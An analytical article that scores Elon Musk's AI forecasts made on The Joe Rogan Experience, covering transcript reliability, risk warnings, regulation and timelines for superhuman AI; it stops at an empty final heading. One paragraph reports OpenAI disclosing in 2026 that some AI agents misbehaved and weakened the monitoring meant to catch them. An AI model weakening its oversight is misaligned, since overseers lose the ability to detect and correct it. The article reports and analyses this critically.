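# Elon Musk's AI claims on The Joe Rogan Experience, 2018–2025, scored

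## What did Musk claim on the show, and how can the claims be scored?

The Joe Rogan Experience (JRE) is a podcast of long interviews that the American comedian Joe Rogan has hosted since 2009. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, made claims about artificial intelligence on six episodes between September 2018 and February 2025. He warned that people would lose control of AI, gave dates by which it would be smarter than people, and made promises about brain implants and self-driving cars. Some of those dates have passed, so those claims can be checked against what happened.

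Musk has a stake in nearly everything he forecast. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT. He left in 2018 and founded another AI company five years later, according to Sportskeeda. That company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. He also founded Neuralink, which is developing a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Tesla sells cars partly on the promise that they will drive themselves.

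Musk was often forecasting his own products. Fortune (2024), reporting one of his dates for superhuman AI, noted that his forecasts are often premature, especially about things he is trying to sell. The following year, while demonstrating Grok 4, which he called the smartest AI in the world, he predicted that the idea of humans running an economy would come to seem quaint (Fortune, 2025).

He did much the same in Rogan's studio. In 2018 he told Rogan that merging with AI was probably the best outcome for people, and in the same answer said this was Neuralink's purpose, according to The Singju Post's transcript. In 2024 he and Rogan tried to get Grok to write rude jokes on air. It did badly, and they agreed that it needed work. In 2025 Musk had Rogan ask Grok a question, NBC Miami reported. None of this makes a forecast wrong, and the head of a company should know better than an outsider how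 close its product is. But he also gains if customers and investors believe the product is close, which is a reason to check whether his misses cluster around things he sells.

### The six episodes

| Episode | Date | AI subjects |
|---|---|---|
| #1169 | 7 September 2018 | Loss of human control over AI; AI as a weapon; slow regulation; merging with AI through Neuralink; Tesla's Autopilot |
| #1470 | 7 May 2020 | When Neuralink would first implant a person, and what the device might repair; how artificial neural networks resemble brains |
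| #1609 | 11 February 2021 | Date confirmed, Musk's wording on AI not confirmed |
| #2054 | By 1 November 2023 | Date confirmed to within days, Musk's wording on AI not confirmed |
| #2223 | 4 November 2024 | Grok; self-driving and humanoid robots at Tesla; finding meaning once machines do the work; the odds of a good outcome |
| #2281 | 28 February 2025 | When AI would surpass one person and then everyone combined; the odds of annihilation; Grok |

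Musk returned to the show on 31 October 2025, according to the show notes for The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2404* (2025). That episode is outside the scored set, but it is useful for checking whether he later changed a predicted date without saying so, which would be evidence about the original prediction.

Most of the dates are easy to confirm. The date of #1169 is uncertain by one day. Highsnobiety called it Thursday's show, which would be 6 September, while Fortune's *Weed, Flamethrowers, and AI* (2018), a Bloomberg story, went online at 5:14 a.m. Eastern time on the 7th. Both fit a late-evening stream in California, and a one-day difference doesn't change any score. Tesla North (2021) reported #1609 on the day it came out, and Axios' *Musk defends DOGE, slams AP in interview with Joe Rogan* (2025) did the same for #2281.

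*Joe Rogan and Elon Musk podcast #2054* (matijagrcic, 2023), a GitHub post from late on 1 November 2023, contains the text of a YouTuber's reaction video. The YouTuber describes episode #2054 as having just come out, so it came out no later than that day and probably very shortly before the post.

Episode #2223 is easy to confuse with other episodes. One timestamped transcript comes from a YouTube repost titled *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* (2024), which sounds like a different conversation but is #2223. The description gives that number and the date 4 November 2024. The talk opens with Musk's ranking in the video game Diablo, which matches the opening in Dexerto's *Elon Musk shocks Joe Rogan with his Diablo 4 ranking*, and later turns into a long appeal to vote in an upcoming election. The Express Tribune's *Joe Rogan endorses Donald Trump in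 2024 election* (2024) also places the interview just before the polls opened. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2223 (2024)*, a page on a site that collects Musk's stated beliefs, notes that one web address on The Singju Post mentions #2223 but redirects to #1169. Anyone who copied quotations from there would attribute Musk's 2018 statements to the 2024 interview.

### How far to trust the transcripts

A claim counts here only if Musk's own words are in a transcript or recording, not just a journalist's paraphrase. For example, CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk On Joe Rogan* reported that Musk spoke in #1169 of new functions that Tesla was about to turn on in Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. That is a good lead, but scoring the claim requires his exact words, including any hedges.

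Full transcripts by outside parties exist for #1169 and #1470, and they are good enough for most purposes. They are not exact. Right at the start of #1169, Rogan thanks Musk for coming. The Singju Post has Musk reply "Hey, welcome", where the automated transcript, Sonix's *Joe Rogan Experience #1169*, has "You're welcome". Nothing hangs on that. Other slips matter more:

- The Singju Post has Musk say that AI "isn't formed strangely by the human limbic system", the limbic system being the part of the brain associated with emotion and drives. His next sentence calls AI "in large part our ID writ large", which only makes sense if he said "is informed". Two words that sound alike have turned the claim into its opposite.
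- Someone, or some program, seems to have stripped the filler word "like" from much of the Singju text and taken the meaningful ones with it. Rogan's "To chimps like me" comes out as "To chimps me". A clean-up that heavy could remove a hedge as well.
- In places the text breaks one sentence across two speakers, so that Musk appears to start a thought about AI improving itself and Rogan to finish it.
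- Press quotations drift further. TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) has Musk saying "I try to convince people to slow down AI"; The Singju Post has "tried". Since he went on to call the effort futile, the past tense is the better reading.

The transcript of #1470 is better. Rev's *Joe Rogan Elon Musk Podcast Transcript May 7, 2020* (2020) timestamps every turn, so anyone can find a passage in the recording (the Neuralink forecast is at 15:50), and it marks crosstalk and inaudible words. The transcription service Happy Scribe has a second version. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #1470 (2020)* rates Rev's transcript as more trustworthy and found each of its quotations there word for word.

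The transcripts of the later episodes are patchier. The #2223 transcript jumps from about 6:37 to 38:47 and again from about 1:15 to 1:23, and its speaker labels are sometimes swapped. At 1:48:06 the person labelled Joe Rogan says "as a comedian, I think you would agree", which is clearly Musk talking to Rogan. The transcript contains only three brief passages on AI: Tesla's work on self-driving and robots at 1:43:57, Rogan's question about Grok at 1:45:42, and an account of how Grok was trained at 1:46:42. None of them includes a date. Musk Wiki, working from a full transcript, also found only undated remarks about AI in the episode. It caught the dated forecasts in #2281, so it would probably have caught any here. #2223 therefore yields no AI claim that can be tied to a date.

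Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* checked each of its Musk quotations against The Singju Post's full transcript and left out the lines Grok spoke in the studio. The quotations give the wording of two dated forecasts and one probability. They lack timestamps and Rogan's questions, so they are better evidence of what Musk said than of what he was answering. The site is also less reliable on context. It calls #2223 his third appearance and #2281 his fourth, but they were his fifth and sixth. Tesla North had already counted #1609 as his third in 2021.

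The remaining two episodes, #1609 and #2054, yield no datable AI claim on the evidence below. Tesla North's notice gives the date and length of #1609, nearly three and a half hours, but nothing Musk said. The text for #2054 mixes the YouTuber's commentary with the voices from the podcast, so it is unsafe to quote. A forecast attributed to either episode needs a clean transcript or a recording before it can count. The same caution applies to #2404 because Speak AI's *#2404* is an unedited automatic transcript that numbers the speakers and does not name them.

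### The scores and the rules

Each claim gets one of five scores. To see how they differ, imagine a guest who says on 1 January 2020 that a company will sell a flying bicycle within two years.

| Score | Meaning | The flying bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | The thing happened by the stated date | It goes on sale in June 2021 |
| Late | It happened, but after the stated date | It goes on sale on 1 January 2025 |
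| Miss | The date has passed and it has not happened | It is still not on sale in December 2026 |
| Open | The date has not yet passed | The guest had said "within ten years" |
| Not scorable | There is no date, or no test that could show the claim false | The guest had said "bicycles will fly one day" |

A score of Late is more informative with a number beside it. The delay factor is the time something actually took divided by the time forecast for it:

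delay factor = actual time ÷ forecast time

The bicycle that arrives in January 2025 took five years against a forecast of two, so its delay factor is 2.5. A factor of 1 or less is a Hit. A Miss has only a minimum factor, which rises every month. A bicycle that still hasn't arrived by December 2026 has taken nearly seven years, so its factor is already about 3.5. The factor doesn't show how long the delay was. A one-month job that takes two months and a ten-year job that takes twenty years both have a factor of 2, so the delay in months or years should appear beside it.

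Each prediction's time limit runs from the day of the episode, so "less than a year", said on 7 May 2020, expired on 7 May 2021. "Next year" runs until 31 December of the following year, which gives Musk more time if he says it early in the year. On 28 February 2025 it allowed 22 months, while that December it would have allowed about 12. If he gave a range, the later date is the deadline. This favours him slightly, but using the earlier date would mean marking him wrong about a date he never committed to.

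Hedged dates are scored with the hedge printed alongside, so that a reader can count a hedged Miss for less than a flat one. In 2020, for example, Musk said "I think we may be able to" implant the Neuralink device within a year, followed by another "I think". Read strictly, that claim is almost impossible to refute, since something that may happen also may not. But Musk hedges so often that excusing every hedged date would leave very little to score, while dropping the hedges would make him sound surer than he was. A "best case" date is the early end of what the speaker expects, so missing it is much less of a failure. Sometimes the phrase isn't attached to a forecast. In #1169, Musk's "best case scenario" was that people would merge with AI, which is a hope with no date.

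Rogan's words never count as Musk's, because Rogan tends to put things more dramatically and Musk tends to murmur assent. In 2018 Rogan asked whether the point of no return was "decades away or years away" and spoke of a "doomsday countdown". Musk replied that it was not necessarily a doomsday countdown. When Rogan changed it to an "out of control countdown", Musk said yes, but still gave no date. It would be easy to misreport this exchange as a forecast by Musk that AI would escape control within years. Grok's lines don't count as Musk's either, even though his company built it.

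One outcome cannot refute a probability. In #2281 Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. Humanity's survival would be consistent with that forecast, which implies an 80 percent chance of survival, but also with a forecast of 1 percent. Forecasters are usually scored by collecting many of their forecasts and checking whether, for example, the events they give a 20 percent chance happen about a fifth of the time. That method doesn't work for an event that can happen only once, but readers can still check whether Musk gives similar odds from one interview to the next.

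Finally, a claim needs a fixed test before anyone looks at the result, because loose phrases about AI can cover very different abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. An AI could beat the best mathematicians and still fall short of that, so whether "smarter than any human" has come true depends heavily on which abilities the speaker meant. Claims about self-driving cars can be just as ambiguous. In supervised driving, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch and be ready to take over. A driverless car needs nobody inside to watch the road. "The car drives itself" could describe either, even though supervised driving can arrive years before driverless cars.

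## Have his warnings about AI risk and regulation held up?

Musk's five warnings from 2018 have held up fairly well in substance, with one large exception. The rules make all five Not scorable because he gave no date for any of them. Two also weren't forecasts, since one described his own past efforts and the other gave advice. Events since 2018 are still evidence for or against all five.

| Claim in #1169 | Why it is Not scorable | How it stands in December 2026 |
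|---|---|---|
| People will use AI as a weapon, and this is probably the first serious danger | No date | Has come true |
| AI will be outside human control | No date, no clear test | Has not happened |
| Years of urging regulation were "futile" | About the past | Fair in 2018, out of date now |
| Rules come years after the harm, which is too slow for AI | No date for "too late" | Right about the delay, only partly right about the order |
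| Government should gain insight first, then make rules | Advice | Some governments have done roughly this |

### AI as a weapon

In The Singju Post's transcript, Musk says it will be "very tempting" to use AI as a weapon, then adds, "In fact, it will be used as a weapon." He thought the danger on the way to "serious AI" would most likely be people using it against each other.

The first half was a safe prediction. The Pentagon had begun Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, in 2017, and Google employees had protested against their company's involvement months before Musk spoke to Rogan. In 2021, United Nations experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. In 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which criminals used AI-generated likenesses of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call,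 after which the worker paid out about $25 million.

Musk ranked people misusing AI as a greater danger than AI systems acting on their own. This ranking was the more informative part of his warnings, and it looks right so far, because misuse has caused much more known harm. But he left out unintended harm from ordinary products, such as a hiring program that discriminates.

### "We will not control it"

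Musk's warning about losing control of AI is the large exception. He said that AI was "definitely going to be outside of human control", and later that "one thing is for sure, we will not control it." He never hedged about this, though he did hedge about whether the result would be good or bad.

It's less clear what he meant. When Rogan asked how far away a truly sentient AI was, Musk gave no date and talked about companies and Google instead. He said Google and its users were already "one giant cybernetic collective", with everyone's searches helping to program the AI. He called humanity "the biological bootloader for AI", after the small program that starts a computer's main software. He said people would build greater and greater intelligence until they made up only a tiny share of it. In that case, people could gradually lose control without any machine disobeying them, and one could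 argue that this had already begun in 2018. A stricter test is whether the people running an AI can still correct it or shut it down when it acts against their wishes.

During 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had misbehaved. Some agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour. These cases are evidence for Musk's worry, which in 2018 rested mostly on argument. If developers can't reliably get today's agents to follow instructions, they have little reason to assume they will be able to do so with much more capable ones.

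Some agents do act against instructions on particular tasks, but that doesn't establish Musk's much broader claim that "we will not control it", which covers all sufficiently advanced AI, forever. A company that can investigate its agents' misbehaviour and then retrain or withdraw them has had a failure of control, perhaps a serious one, but hasn't lost control for good. Musk's certainty went well beyond the evidence in 2018 and still does.

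### Regulation

Musk told Rogan that he had warned everyone he could, including Barack Obama, Congress and a meeting of all 50 state governors, and that "no one seemed to realize where this was going." Asked whether people were more inclined to listen now, he answered, "Maybe they will. So far they haven't," so he did not predict that his warnings would keep failing.

Musk advised government to set up a committee to understand AI before trying to regulate it. The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023 come close to this. They test advanced models and study the risks, but can't make rules for companies. Others also wanted something similar, and there is no good evidence that the idea came from Musk.

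Musk said oversight normally comes years after a new technology causes damage or death, following an outcry, an investigation, a committee and rulemaking. His example was seat belts, which he said carmakers fought for "more than a decade". That roughly fits the history, since the American carmaker Nash offered belts in 1949 and federal rules required them in new cars from 1968. With AI, Musk argued, "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous."

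The European Union's AI Act is the best test of this, and by that test he was about half right. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, but its powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers began on 2 August 2026, more than five years later. That is slow, given that ChatGPT appeared and spread around the world in between. But the Commission proposed the law without waiting for an AI disaster, so it didn't follow the order that Musk called normal. Whether the powers came too late depends on when AI became, or will become, dangerous enough to matter, and Musk never said how anyone would know.

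### From regulators to "woke" AI

In his later appearances, Musk's focus shifts from who oversees AI to what values its makers put into it. The quotations from #1609 and #2054 help trace this shift, but they aren't scored because they come from press reports.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* has no date or episode number, but it describes a three-and-a-half-hour conversation, which fits #1609 in February 2021. By then Musk wanted more than a committee; he asked for an agency like the ones that regulate American aviation, food and drugs. Rogan doubted that government could do the job, and Musk replied that companies were more likely to capture an industry body than a public one. He said somebody had to tell companies, including Tesla, Facebook and Google, what was acceptable. He compared government to a referee, who is annoying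 at times but better than no referee. He also granted that an agency would leave "some significant risk".

Musk repeated his seat belt comparison, this time describing longer resistance from carmakers. He said they had fought belts "for decades", then moments later said ten to twenty years.

Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023) dates #2054 to 31 October 2023, which fits the "Happy Halloween" near the start of matijagrcic's text. Musk was still asking for "some kind of regulatory oversight", and called AI "maybe more dangerous than a nuclear bomb". His new argument was that an AI might conclude that humanity should die out if programmers built in the values that he thought had ruined downtown San Francisco. As an example of those values, he cited Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who had said that the world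 would be better with no people in it.

Knight is a poor example, because an AI that shared his actual views would campaign for smaller families. He wants people to stop having children, and put "voluntary" in his movement's name to make clear that it opposes mass murder and forced birth control. The YouTuber in matijagrcic's text looked up the newspaper profile of Knight during the episode and read some of it aloud.

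A year later, on #2223, Musk's quoted remarks about regulation were about government in general. He compared the effect of regulation to Gulliver "being tied down by a million little strings", according to Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2223*. This doesn't strictly contradict what he said in 2021, when he already complained that California had more referees than players. But in the passages that have been transcribed or quoted, he no longer argued for an AI regulator.

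Musk has warned that chatbots' politics could be dangerous. In *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* he says that Grok is much like ChatGPT, but without "the woke parameters". He then says that Google's chatbot Gemini had rated misgendering the former Olympian Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, as worse than nuclear war. By episode #2281, he was using the story to argue that an AI taught that misgendering is the worst possible thing might kill everyone to make sure it never happens, as quoted in Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281*. He also feared a "woke nanny AI that is omnipotent", which he called "a miserable outcome".

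The underlying idea is sound. A powerful system that pursues one goal above everything else may reach it in a way nobody wanted, and AI safety researchers worried about that long before anyone argued over woke chatbots. But the politics add nothing to the argument, because any overriding goal could pose this risk, whether it is preventing misgendering or making paperclips. A chatbot's silly answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence that the system has such a goal or would act on it.

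Musk's remedy has the same weakness. He called Grok "at least aspirationally a maximally truth-seeking AI", and the worrying word is "maximally". When he launched xAI in 2023, he argued that a curious AI would find humanity interesting and so not wipe it out. Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher quoted in the Chinook Observer, objected that models can't be curious because they aren't sentient. That doesn't settle much, since developers could presumably train a model to seek out information even if it feels nothing. The harder problem is that an AI could find humanity interesting and still treat it badly, just as biologists who find mice interesting still experiment on them.

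The new emphasis seems inconsistent with what Musk said in 2018. Axios' *Elon Musk*, which covers an interview for the television programme "Axios on HBO", quotes him calling it "insane" that people worried more about "what name somebody called someone else" than about AI destroying humanity. By 2025, his main example of how AI might destroy humanity was a dispute over what to call someone.

### A 20 percent chance of annihilation

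On episode #2281, Musk put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent and said there was "only" a 20 percent chance of annihilation. According to Sportskeeda, this came after a question about whether AI might help with engineering problems such as heat shields, which may explain the "only". Musk said the future would be "either super awesome or super bad".

The 20 percent figure is at the top of the range Musk usually gave, which stayed steady for a year. At a conference in March 2024, he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20 percent, saying that he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. On #2223 that November, he put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 80 percent, perhaps 90, according to Musk Wiki's paraphrase.

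His tone had changed more since 2018. Back then he said AI "could be terrible and it could be great", and that it wasn't clear which. By #2054 he was calling a good outcome the most likely one. It's hard to know how much of this is a considered change of mind, because he also said on #1169, "I'd rather be optimistic and wrong than pessimistic and right", and someone who holds that view may overstate the odds of a good outcome.

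Neither 20 percent nor the 10–20 percent range can be scored yet, because neither has a deadline. Even if there were one and humanity got past it, that would only slightly favour a sceptic who had said 1 percent. The ratio of the chances that the sceptic and Musk gave survival is:

0.99 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.24

It is also unclear what the 20 percent covers. If there is an 80 percent chance of a good outcome and a 20 percent chance of annihilation, that leaves no probability for the omnipotent nanny scenario, in which some people would presumably survive. Perhaps Musk used "annihilation" to mean any very bad outcome, which would make this a different and probably less frightening forecast.

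Musk still felt vindicated, saying on #2281 that he had always thought AI would be far smarter than people and an existential risk, "and that's turning out to be true." Whether the first claim holds up depends on the dates he gave for superhuman AI. AI's progress doesn't confirm the second, because AI would also improve in the good outcome, which he considered 80 percent likely.

### What he did

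In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on more powerful models. In July he announced xAI, which would build them. He had incorporated the company on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared, according to Nevada business records. This timing strengthens the obvious charge that he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up.

At xAI's launch, he replied that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it well. On #2281 he gave a similar reason for helping to start OpenAI. He had wanted "the opposite of Google", which he thought paid too little attention to safety. He had said something similar years earlier on #1169, when he admitted to "a more fatalistic attitude" about AI and, explaining why people should merge with it, said "If you can't beat it, join it."

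This position is coherent, and plenty of people at AI companies hold some version of it. It is also very convenient, because almost anyone could use it to justify building almost anything, as long as a competitor seemed worse. Luke Muehlhauser, an AI policy researcher, wrote before xAI existed that Musk seemed to feel the danger "in his bones" and was spending much of his time and money on it. Muehlhauser was probably right, but Musk's sincerity doesn't guarantee that xAI is run safely.

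The best evidence in Musk's favour is his support for California's SB 1047, even though it would have regulated his own company, xAI, if its models grew large enough. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. In August 2024 Musk said that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In 2025 xAI also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, but refused to sign the rest.

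Grok's record is the best evidence against Musk. In May 2025 the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July it praised Hitler. xAI apologised and traced the problem to instructions that included not being afraid to offend the politically correct, which is close to the pitch Musk had made to Rogan that February. Also in July, users noticed that the new Grok 4, though meant to be truth-seeking, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish with a new model, and didn't publish one until August.

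Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children without consent. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. Musk had given the rule for Grok on #2223: "provided what you're asking for is legal, it should do it." Many of those images were illegal in many places, so Grok did not meet even that standard. The rule was also a weak safeguard because, as Musk had told Rogan in 2018, the law often takes years to catch up with a new technology.

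## When did he say AI would surpass people, and was he right?

Musk's forecasts have been too early so far, but his error is probably smaller than that of most AI researchers, whose forecasts were too late. His 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 was a Miss on the most natural reading. A similar forecast he gave Rogan in February 2025 is still Open, with about twelve weeks left. The deadline for his larger claim in that episode, that AI would outdo everyone combined, is the end of 2030.

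### Dates on the show

By 2018 Musk was sure that AI would surpass people. In episode #1169 he said "we will not be able to hold a candle to AI", according to The Singju Post. But when Rogan asked whether the danger was years or decades away, Musk didn't say. He compared the arrival of such an AI to a black hole, because nobody can predict what happens past the event horizon. The comparison explains why he wouldn't describe the world afterwards, but it doesn't explain why he gave no date.

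In #1470, in May 2020, he worried about AI becoming "vastly beyond us and decoupled from human will" (Rev transcript), but again didn't say when. Neither #1609 nor #2054 contains a confirmed predicted date. Two days after #2054, he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would be smarter than the smartest human. He compared it to a genie whose wishes tend to end badly, according to Fortune (2023), but didn't name a year. In #2223, he asked how people would find meaning once machines could do everything better, but didn't say when that would happen.

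In episode #2281, recorded on 28 February 2025, Musk said AI was trending toward being "smarter than the smartest human by maybe next year or a couple years", as quoted by Musk Wiki. He expected AI "smarter than all humans combined" to arrive "around 2029 or 2030, probably".

The first forecast expires on 28 February 2027, if "a couple years" means two, and the second on 31 December 2030. Musk hedged both. He introduced the first as a forecast about "silicon consciousness". If he had meant that literally, it would be Not scorable, because no accepted test can show whether an AI is conscious, whereas one can at least try to test whether it is smarter than people.

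### Dates elsewhere

In July 2020, eleven weeks after #1470, Musk told The New York Times that AI was on course to be "vastly smarter than humans" and that the time frame was "less than five years from now", as quoted in Swarajya's *Artificial Intelligence Will Be Vastly Smarter Than Humans Within Five Years* (2020). He added that this didn't mean everything would go to hell in five years, only that things would "get unstable or weird". The prediction of instability has held up better, but it would be hard to disprove.

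In May 2022 he moved the date back, telling Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. At a New York Times conference in November 2023 he brought it forward again, saying that an AI able to write a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology was less than three years away.

Musk made his best-known forecast in March 2024, after the inventor Ray Kurzweil told Rogan that AI would match any person by 2029. Sportskeeda reported that Musk replied to a clip of the episode. He wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and probably smarter than everyone combined by 2029, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*.

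He repeated the forecast in April to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He said he expected an AI smarter than any one person "probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*).

Musk gave two more sets of dates in January 2026. Fortune reported that he said on the podcast Moonshots that AGI would arrive that year and that he was confident AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. He was more careful at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes him as saying that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year. He said AI would reach that point no later than 2027, and gave 2030 or 2031 as the date when it would be smarter than everyone combined.

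The table uses the latest date that each statement allows, and counts "by 2029" as running to the end of that year.

| When he said it | Where | Deadline for beating any one person | Deadline for beating everyone combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | The New York Times | July 2025 | None given |
| May 2022 | Twitter | End of 2029 | None given |
| November 2023 | New York Times conference | November 2026 | None given |
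| March 2024 | X | End of 2025 | End of 2029 |
| April 2024 | Tangen interview | End of 2025 | April 2029 |
| February 2025 | JRE #2281 | February 2027 | End of 2030 |
| October 2025 | JRE #2404 | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Early January 2026 | Moonshots | End of 2026 | End of 2030 |
| Late January 2026 | Davos | End of 2027 | End of 2031 |
| June 2026 | A public event | June 2028 | None given |
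| July 2026 | The Economist | None given | July 2031 |

Musk's deadline for AI to surpass any one person has slipped slightly faster than time has passed. In March 2024 he predicted it would happen by the end of 2025. By June 2026, according to NDTV, he was saying one to two years, which means June 2028 at the latest. The deadline had moved 30 months in 27 months. Using the early end of each range, it moved about 18 months, a smaller but still large delay.

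Molla pointed out in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI* that about two years had passed since Musk said AGI was two years away. Morris had described Musk's April 2024 forecast as a speed-up from his earlier forecast of 2029. It was, but the new date was also within six months of the deadline Musk had set in 2020.

His predicted date for AI surpassing all humans combined has held up better, moving from 2029 to 2030 or 2031. Still, he put it five years away in April 2024 and "roughly five years" away in July 2026, the latter according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of his interview with The Economist. In that interview he also came close to answering Rogan's question from 2018. Asked whether people would still be in control in ten years, he said he thought it was unlikely and compared them to chimpanzees trying to stay in charge of humans.

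Episode #2404 doesn't show whether he had changed his mind by October 2025. Press reports of the episode quoted him as saying that AI would generate most of what people watch and listen to within five or six years, which could happen without AI being smarter than anyone.

### What "smarter than the smartest human" could mean

Musk's easiest claim to defend is about the breadth of AI's knowledge. In July 2025 he called Grok 4 "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", Fortune reported. No graduate student has studied every discipline, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. If Musk meant breadth by "smarter", he was forecasting something that had already happened by 2023, when ChatGPT could answer questions on more subjects than any person could.

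Mathematics is a much better test, because a proof is either right or wrong and the best human mathematicians have already tried the famous problems. At the end of 2025, AI was good at contest mathematics but not clearly the best. In July of that year, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, while five of the students solved all six.

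Within a year this looked very different. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October the company posted solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The model had tried about 4,000, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. No human mathematician could match that across so many areas. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, appeared in November.

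By this test, the March 2024 forecast was Late, by about five months if the Erdős result is enough and eleven if the test requires the Riemann hypothesis. That is a delay factor of 1.2 to 1.5. The #2281 forecast was a Hit.

Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that solving problems is only part of what great mathematicians do. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but called this a proxy for the real goal, understanding. I think they're right about mathematics, but their point helps Musk's critics only a little, since people had long treated solving such problems as strong evidence of genius.

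The evidence on software is more mixed. AI beat the best people on short, well-defined problems before Musk's 2025 deadline. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven. Long tasks were harder for AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon it had measured by the end of 2025 was about five hours.

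In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the time horizon of AI models at up to 27 hours. A model with that horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would take it to around 50 hours by the #2281 deadline. METR also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled professionals it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, though these people were not the best programmers alive. This is good evidence that AI can outdo a typical expert at much of the job, but weaker evidence that it can outdo the smartest human.

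The strictest test is whether AI can match people at every kind of thinking, and the people best placed to claim that it can haven't done so. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis still expected AGI to take two to three years. He has proposed giving an AI only what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. That is close to a literal test of "smarter than the smartest human".

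His co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can, which is a lower standard than Musk's.

| What "smarter" means | March 2024 forecast | #2281 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about more subjects than any person | Already true when he said it | Already true when he said it |
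| Solves famous open problems in mathematics | Late | Hit |
| Does long software tasks as well as skilled professionals | Late | Hit |
| Matches or beats any person at every kind of thinking | Miss | Open |

The last row seems closest to what Musk meant. He said "any human" without limiting it to a subject, and Molla notes that he typically uses AGI to mean technology smarter than the smartest human. His later statements also support this reading. In January 2026 he forecast that AI might pass the test by the end of that year, so he probably didn't think it had passed in 2025. In June he still thought it was one to two years away, so he hadn't counted #2281's first forecast as fulfilled by then either.

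His November 2023 forecast had the most concrete test, and its deadline was 29 November 2026. AI had invented new things by then. In October 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models had, without human input, found the core of a new algorithm for a famous logic problem. The forecast looks like a Hit if inventing new technology was enough, but if the same AI also had to write like Rowling, the score depends on the judge's taste in novels.

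### Smarter than everyone combined

It isn't obvious how to add up the intelligence of eight billion people, but Musk sometimes does it by counting computing power. In the Tangen interview, he said that "the total amount of sentient compute" would probably exceed all humans in five years, DailyAI reported. If we ignore the word "sentient", we can roughly check whether his date makes sense.

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. One of Nvidia's H100 chips does roughly that many. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s, and that the total was growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, reaching one chip per person would take:

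log(8 billion ÷ 15 million) ÷ log(3.3) ≈ 5.3 years

That gives 2031, close to Musk's dates. But Carlsmith thought the figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2027 to 2035. Musk also gave a much faster growth rate, telling Tangen that the computers dedicated to AI were growing at least tenfold a year.

More importantly, computing power isn't the same as intelligence. Eight billion copies of a mediocre AI wouldn't necessarily discover anything that one copy couldn't. So this calculation shows only that Musk's date isn't absurd, and the forecast stays Open.

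### Who was closer?

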